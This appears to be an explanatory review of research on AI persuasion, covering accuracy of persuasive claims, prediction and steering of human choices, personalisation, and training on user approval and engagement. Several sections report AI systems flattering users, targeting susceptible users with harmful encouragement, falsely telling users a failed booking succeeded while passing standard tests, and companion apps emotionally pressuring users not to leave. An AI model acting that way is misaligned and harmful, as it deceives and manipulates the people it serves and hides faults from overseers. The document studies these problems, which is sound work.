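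The models were usually less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which had made it much more persuasive, also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. Reward models lowered the share for the open models by only 2.2 points.

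To estimate the effect of combining every persuasive method, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. Their average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. Participants in these conversations therefore heard about 16 true claims and seven false ones, compared with about five true and one false in an average conversation.

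The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers instructed one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they simply asked it for facts. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions, where those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product of volume, perhaps because a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

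When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims in the contest results, the R² fell from 0.89 to 0.75, as one would expect if inaccurate claims also persuade. But in the *Science* experiments, training open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

A persuader limited to truthful arguments loses much more of its effect when its position is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. With OpenAI's usual safeguards, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In a further experiment, the researchers told the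 model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

The instruction cut the share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. The number of checkable claims about the theory hardly changed, falling from an average of 12.6 per conversation to 12.0 (counting both sides). The model lost more than half of its power to promote conspiracies while making almost as many claims, which suggests that volume isn't all that matters. The comparison is less secure because the two experiments recruited participants separately, but the drop is large. The subject probably explains the difference from the political experiments. Both sides of an argument about housing policy can draw on plenty of true facts, whereas someone arguing that the moon landings were faked has very few.

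### Whether listeners notice

Audiences can protect themselves from a persuader that makes things up by trusting it less, but only if they notice the falsehoods. In the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who had heard mostly false claims were hardly more suspicious than people who had heard mostly true ones. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

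Costello and colleagues similarly found that participants thought the chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the one debunking it, and was no more biased. This may be partly because participants had picked theories they found half-credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them.

Debunking did have some advantages over promoting conspiracy theories. In the first of these experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, debunking changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of participants, while promotion did so in 7%. Debunking also improved the accuracy of mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect on them. This matters because false beliefs do more damage when people pass them on.

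People also responded well when somebody else checked the claims. After the conversations promoting a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. With the standard GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. Outside an experiment, nobody arranges this kind of correction.

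If listeners cannot filter out inaccurate claims, accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models, as Hackenburg and colleagues conclude. Some models in their contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Costello and colleagues found that one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. A persuasive AI could even leave people better informed if it replaced less accurate advocacy. This would not be very hard to achieve, because much political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

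### Steering with true evidence

A persuader can also steer people without saying anything false. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report the result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

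Take 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them, because 30% is below her threshold. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one. He designs it so that the result is incriminating for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, a rate of three in seven. An incriminating result then has this meaning:

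Chance of guilt = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That just reaches the judge's threshold, so she convicts in all 60 cases and acquits the other 40 defendants, who are certainly innocent. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases even though the judge knows that only 30% of the defendants are guilty and makes no error of reasoning.

The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Averaged over all the possible results, the judge's estimate of the chance of guilt must equal the 30% she started with. She convicts only when she thinks that chance is at least 50%, so if she convicts in a share *p* of cases, 0.5 × *p* can be no more than 0.3, and *p* can be no more than 0.6. If she required a 90% chance of guilt, the same calculation would limit him to convictions in at most a third of cases, barely more than the 30% in which the defendant is guilty.

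The prosecutor's evidence does not reduce the number of mistakes the judge makes. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have let 30 guilty people go, and with the investigation she convicts 30 innocent people instead.

A chatbot with a large stock of true facts can similarly choose what its listener learns, mentioning the studies that favour the tram line and leaving out those that don't. Its listener is in a weaker position than the judge, because she doesn't know how the chatbot picked its facts and nothing requires it to report facts that weaken its case. If she knew it was arguing for one side, she could allow for this, though she would still have to guess what it had left out. Checking each claim would not help her, since all of them would be true.

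## What machines know about the person they are talking to

A persuader that can choose which true facts to mention gains more from that choice if it can predict how the listener will react. It can base that prediction on how people generally choose or on information about this listener. Researchers have measured how well language models predict choices in each of these ways, and in a few simple tasks they have trained a system to steer people's choices.

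### Predicting the next choice

The best-known general model of human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. It holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins. Centaur learned to predict the next key the person would press from everything that had happened so far.

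Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and tested Centaur on them. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice each person actually made. Centaur's average error on their logarithmic scale was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for these tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and also did better on some tasks it had never seen, such as a game with three slot machines. The gain of seven percentage points over the specialised models is solid, but a lot of human behaviour remains unpredicted, and some of that is probably noise that no model could predict.

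Centaur makes each of these predictions from text that includes the person's real choices so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that this is an easy test. Suppose someone sticks with one slot machine for 50 rounds and then switches to the other. A program that always guesses "same as last time" will be right on nearly every round, but if it plays the game alone, it will never switch. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone in a game where the better machine changed halfway through, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour from Centaur playing alone in other tests. The two teams also disagree about one task they both tried, though they measured different things in it.

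This weakness hardly matters for a chatbot in mid-conversation, because it receives each reply before it writes the next message. It matters much more for anyone who wants to test a campaign on simulated people, because those simulations have to behave realistically on their own.

Other critics suspect that Centaur merely continues patterns in the sequence of key presses. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. The researchers replaced the instructions with an order to always press J, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. This is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, so a good predictor should not have switched to predicting J.

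Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more thoroughly with 14 smaller models trained on the same data. When the researchers blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance. The record of past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' accuracy.

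Oh and Gobet also found that a model about a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it on new people doing familiar experiments. On unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 models beat the best model with no training on human choices. So where there are plenty of records of people's behaviour, a small model can already predict them about as well as a large one. An online shop with years of records of customers' clicks is in roughly that position, but a system that has to predict people in a new kind of situation is not.

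Psychologists have a deeper objection to Centaur. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and critics in a *Science* news report by O'Grady (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can. These are good reasons to doubt Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a persuader doesn't need one if it can predict what the customer will do.

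In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur instead of on people, and revised their theories of how people choose between options with several features. The revised theories predicted the results of ten experiments with real people better than standard theories did. However, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently made models behave less like people. Persuasive chatbots may therefore be worse at simulating their listeners than the same models were before post-training.

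### Simulating particular people

Centaur's only information about a person is the choices they have made in the experiment. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model much more. They had 1,052 American adults each talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their political views. They then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) one person's transcript and had it answer 150 questions from a national social survey as that person would.

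| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

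The last row is a sensible benchmark because a model can't be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a share of people's own consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. By that measure, giving the most common answer to every question would score about 75% on the current numbers. Using the interview and survey answers together closes about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, which is still impressive.

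Demographic facts such as age, race and political leaning barely helped to simulate a person's answers. A simulation given only these facts matched a generic simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. A simulation given the interview and survey answers matched the person more often than it matched the generic simulation.

Much less than two hours of talk would have been enough. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary also made little difference, so the model was mostly using what people had said rather than how they had said it. Some answers were in the transcript, and the model inferred others. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.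 The interview and surveys also improved predictions of personality, reducing the average error on a five-point scale to 0.47, from 0.65 with demographic facts. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, their answers differed from their original ones by an average of 0.30.

These findings concern what people say about themselves, but Park and colleagues also had participants play five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict what participants would do in these games. Its average error with them was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 from guessing the average choice for each game. The simulated players favoured whatever earned the most money more than the real participants did. Similarly, in the petition experiments, success at changing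 attitudes did not predict success at getting signatures.

A campaign might still want to test its messages on simulated voters. Park and colleagues compared real and simulated participants in five psychology experiments and found that the simulations exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9 even with the full data. The simulations mostly ranked the effects correctly by size, with a correlation of 0.92, but this is based on only five experiments. If the pattern holds, simulated voters could help a campaign pick its better message but badly mislead it about how many votes that message would win.

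### Training a system to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed how to use predictions of people's behaviour to influence it. They first trained a small neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, until it could predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network, rewarding it whenever the network made the choice they wanted. The trained adversary then played against people, while the first network tracked each player's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of what the player had experienced.

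In the first task, players chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won. The adversary was meant to make them prefer one square, the target, but had to assign 25 wins to each. The 157 players still chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% one might expect from equal wins.

The adversary achieved this by timing the wins. It put the target's wins on rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to see them. For example, some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a win on the other square in the next round, when such a player would miss it. Each square had as many wins as the rules required, but the player would conclude that the other square hardly ever won.

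The second task tested attention over 350 quick trials. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. Players made an average of 11.7 mistakes with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order. The effect is small, but it shows that a system can exploit weaknesses people share without knowing anything about the person it is dealing with.

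In the third task, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once the player trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method for a fairer purpose, training an adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them.

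In simulation, an adversary was much more effective when it had trained against an accurate model of the player. An adversary trained against a model of human players got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm succeeded 58.1% of the time against the same model.

These tasks were mostly easier for the adversary than real persuasion would be. Players had no reason to prefer left to right, earned one cent per smiling face, and could learn about the squares only from what the adversary showed them. They also made many similar choices in a row with immediate feedback, which is ideal for a system that learns from reactions. A voter has opinions before the conversation starts, hears from other people and can walk away. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary play may be wrong about the unusual situations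 an adversary creates, and their adversary did perform somewhat worse against people than in simulation. The first task was harder than real life in one respect, because the adversary had to reward both choices equally, whereas an online shop doesn't have to reward customers for buying a rival's product.

The closest equivalent in conversation to the trust game's adversary is the reward model described earlier, but it chose one reply at a time. The adversary planned ahead, giving up money early to take more later. A chatbot trained like the adversary might spend its first ten messages winning trust and make its case in the eleventh. It would need to practise on simulated people who hold realistic conversations from start to finish, and Namazova and colleagues' results suggest that imitating people throughout an interaction is much harder than predicting their next choice.

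### The dispute over personalisation

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models persuade better when they have information about their listener, although one would expect them to if they can infer this much about people.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit different personality traits, political ideologies or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that matched the reader's profile were more influential than those that did not. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with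 these facts was more persuasive than human debaters without them, but the facts did not make human debaters more persuasive. Yet in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by far the largest of these studies, personal data added only 0.43 points on average, and none of the three ways of using it added more than a point.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies report their results. The debate experiment's main finding is that personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. If the odds start even, an 81% increase raises the probability from 50% to 64%. The finding also compares a personalised AI with an ordinary human, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Without the data, GPT-4's lead over people was too small to distinguish from chance, but this does not establish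 that the data made the difference. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data directly, as the largest study did with its models. With 900 participants spread over 12 conditions, the debate experiment was also too small to detect a gain of half a point.

The tasks differed as well. Matz and colleagues used single written messages and relied largely on readers' ratings of how persuasive the messages were. A reader can easily prefer an advertisement that suits her personality without changing her mind about anything important. Taste also matters more in choosing a phone than in deciding whether to support a housing policy, where a model can persuade people with facts that would interest almost anybody.

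Even a model given no personal data can adapt to what a person says during a conversation. In the largest study, participants exchanged an average of seven turns with the model, whether or not it had their data. If someone objects that a policy would raise her rent, the model can address that concern without data on her age. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds to the information participants reveal anyway. A single written message cannot adapt in this way, and the debates' fixed structure of opening, rebuttal and conclusion left less room to do so.

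Finally, most of these profiles contained little information about each person. Park and colleagues found that demographic facts hardly improved predictions of a person's answers, so such facts are unlikely to improve persuasion much. The largest study also included people's written reasons for their opinions, but the gain in persuasion was still tiny.

The evidence therefore favours the small estimate for political arguments in a single conversation. None of these three studies tested an assistant that remembers months of someone's questions about their health, money and marriage, so they don't settle how persuasive one would be. Twenty-four minutes of interview improved predictions considerably, and many regular users must have told a chatbot far more than that. The money games suggest that better predictions might not make a model much more persuasive, but this kind of personalisation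 should be tested separately. It could also help a persuader in ways these experiments weren't designed to detect, such as choosing whom to approach and when.

### Whether people recognise the machine

The listener may not know that she is talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges hold two text chats side by side, one with a person and one with a model, and decide after five minutes which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human in 73% of rounds, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With only minimal instructions, they picked it in 36%.

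In the debate experiment, where GPT-4 had no such character to play, participants recognised it about three-quarters of the time. People's ability to spot a machine therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether its operator wants them to. Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, and a five-minute chat between strangers gives a judge little evidence. Someone who talks to the same partner for weeks would have more chances to notice something odd, but also more time to get used to it.

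Knowing that they are talking to an AI gives people only limited protection, since the chatbots in the election experiments shifted the views of voters who knew this. A listener who knows still can't see the AI's instructions, what it has inferred from her messages, or how thousands of earlier listeners reacted to the same argument.

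## Systems trained on approval and engagement

Campaigners, shops and researchers can all instruct a model to persuade, but a model can also learn to influence people without being told to, if its developer trains it on their reactions. After the model answers a question, the user might click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or simply keep chatting. In a form of reinforcement learning, the developer converts that reaction into a reward, a number that training is designed to increase, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones that scored well. The reward records that the user was pleased but not why. She may have liked the answer because it solved her problem, flattered her, or hid a mistake from her.

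### When manipulating a few people pays

Suppose a chatbot can answer either honestly or manipulatively. In this invented example, honest answers earn an average approval of 0.60 from everyone. Manipulative answers earn 0.90 from the 2% of users who are susceptible to them, and 0.20 from everyone else. The chatbot's average approval then depends on whom it manipulates:

Nobody: 0.600

Everybody: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.214

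Only susceptible users: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.606

Training would soon stop the chatbot from manipulating everybody, because that would ruin its ratings. But if the model occasionally manipulates only the susceptible users, training reinforces this because it scores slightly better than honesty. A developer watching the average rating would see it rise from 0.600 to 0.606 and would probably take this for a small improvement.

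The model doesn't need to identify susceptible users perfectly. Manipulating a user gains 0.30 if she is susceptible and loses 0.40 if she isn't, so the expected gain is positive whenever the chance that she is susceptible exceeds 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 57%. When only 2% of users are susceptible, it takes strong clues to put anyone above that threshold, but people do give chatbots such clues, for instance by writing that they trust nobody else.

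Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that ordinary training methods can lead a model to this strategy. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards those the simulated users especially liked and away from those they especially disliked.

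In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by violence, theft or drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. Williams and colleagues then changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them to do harmful things while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of users. It also targeted such users when their descriptions did not mention gullibility, so other distinguishing details may be enough for it to identify them.

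In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking someone whether she really wants to go to New York in such weather. This tactic is harder to recognise as a fault.

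Standard tests missed most of this. After training with 2% susceptible users, the therapy model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before. When the researchers mixed conventional safety data into the training, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The models' test scores did improve, so a developer relying on them would have overestimated how much safer the models had become.

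All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would react. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also very small by current standards, although models of up to 27 billion parameters from another developer learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the training with real people, which would have been expensive and, in some of these settings, unethical.

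### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI, the developer of the most popular chatbot, ran into a milder form of the same problem. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and agreed with them too much. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version.

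OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to relying too much on short-term feedback when trying to improve the model's default personality. On 2 May, the company published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledged that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system outage.

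The longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, also explained that the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But adding it weakened the influence of the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, commented that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

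According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought that the model's behaviour was off, but the company went ahead because trials with a sample of users had gone well. Such trials are a poor way to detect whether training has taught a model to please people at their expense, because asking users whether they are pleased will make such a model look better.

This episode is the clearest public case of user approval making a deployed model worse. However, the explanation is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to confirm the cause. Unlike the simulated therapist's behaviour, the flattery was obvious to many people, so OpenAI heard about it within days. If the model had flattered only a small group of users who enjoyed it, there might have been few complaints.

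Sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, spoke frankly and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to the results Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

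### What sycophantic advice does to judgement

Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study, first released in 2025 and then published in *Science* with an additional experiment, is the best evidence on how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it.

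Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average across several kinds of question, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit users can be wrong about moral questions, but the researchers got similar results when they compared the models with paid raters.

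They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

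After the live conversation, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked with the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

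Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a detectable difference to these judgements. People rated the same advice as less trustworthy and lower in quality when they thought a machine had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Some participants called the sycophantic chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

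One plausible reason for the effect is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Suppose a woman skips a friend's birthday dinner because she is tired, although the friend had booked a table for two. A sycophantic chatbot tells her she was right to look after herself, and the conversation stays on how tired she was. She may learn nothing false, but she doesn't think about how her friend felt.

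In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that criticised it, and included no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were at fault. In the imagined disputes they were at fault, at least by the forum's standard. In the live conversations, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so the critical chatbot may have made some people blame themselves unfairly. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later made up with the other person.

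Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic advice between 9% and 15% higher, trusted the adviser more, and in the live study said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Williams and colleagues had to assume that users would reward harmful answers, but here real people gave higher ratings to advice that probably made them worse judges of their own behaviour. A developer that trains on such ratings will get more of this advice unless something else in the training counteracts it.

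### Whose approval should count

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. This should help against flattery that people come to regret, but over a longer period a system can also change what satisfies people.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the system does. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The same action can therefore score badly before the change and well after it.

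Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob hates the content at first and scores it at −100, but once converted he scores it at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, and the system's goal is to maximise the sum of the scores he gives at each step. Over one step, leaving him alone is better. Over two, the options tie at 0. Over three, showing him the content totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step adds another 100. Over three or more steps, the system therefore does best by converting him, even though he would have refused at the outset.

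Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once, irreversibly. If she would be more satisfied on average after the change than the system could ever make her without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always earn the most reward by changing her. Her objections beforehand, however strong, reduce the system's reward by only a limited amount, while the gain in satisfaction keeps accumulating.

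Planning over a shorter period does not solve the problem in every case either. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the site later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will keep using such headlines. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this. A longer period lets a system account for the delayed harms of its influence, such as lost trust, but it also gives the system time to influence people more slowly and benefit from doing so.

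The researchers compared eight possible goals for such a system and found a serious flaw in each. The table shows six of them.

| Whose preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment, added up over time | Making her easier to satisfy can pay, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Anything is allowed if she approves of it afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
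| Those she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve beyond what she would have managed anyway |
| Her present ones, with no regard for the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| All those she might come to have, which must all find the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often the system may do nothing at all |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the first row. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human ratings resembles the second row, because people rate an answer only after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This analogy does not show that every model trained on ratings manipulates people.

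Banning all influence would also rule out most of what makes a tutor or a therapist useful. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, then tells it to forget the rule and order a burger. She may have abandoned a good resolution or sensibly given up a diet she didn't enjoy, and the assistant can't tell which from the two requests alone. The mathematics doesn't determine which of her preferences should count, but people help each other through such changes all the time without a formal theory. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI assistants could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

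### Companions that resist a goodbye

Developers can also reward engagement, such as how long people chat or how often they return. This matters especially for AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, which all tend to bring in more when people stay longer.

People often say goodbye to an AI companion instead of closing the app, particularly after long conversations, which gives the app a chance to make them stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion, and collected 200 farewells per app. Two of the researchers then judged the replies.

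Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of their replies to farewells. The companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted that she would miss something, claimed to need her, or wrote as if she could not go without permission. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional manipulation. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation, and sold no premium extras at the time.

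The difference between Flourish and the others suggests that business models matter, but Flourish is only one app. The audit also can't show why the replies were clingy. The companies may have instructed their models to keep people talking or rewarded them for it, or the models may have imitated dramatic characters in their training text. De Freitas and colleagues established that the replies were common, and then tested whether they worked.

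They recruited 1,161 adults for this, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then told them to send a farewell message, after which they could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. Jessie answered the farewell with one of six replies, chosen at random.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm day (control) | 16 | 0.2 |
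| Mentions having one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the person's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the person is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the person and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. De Freitas and colleagues report increases in engagement of "up to 14×", but that figure exaggerates the effect because people in the control group sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply increased the extra time about sixfold, from about 15 seconds to a little over a minute and a half. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and said goodbye because the software told them to, so the experiment is a weak guide to how someone would react to a companion they had known for two years.

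Curiosity explained the effect of hinting at one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of manipulative reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were rude ("you're going to stop existing lol"), but many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening even though Jessie had just claimed to be holding them by the arm.

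If a system trained on engagement were rewarded for every extra message, an angry reply, a polite excuse and real interest would all count as equally good. A company concerned with keeping users over the long term might not treat them equally, because in a further experiment the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would abandon the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive language did the most damage. Under commercial pressure, companies may therefore drop the begging but keep the hint about one more thing, which held people longest and which they are less likely to resent.

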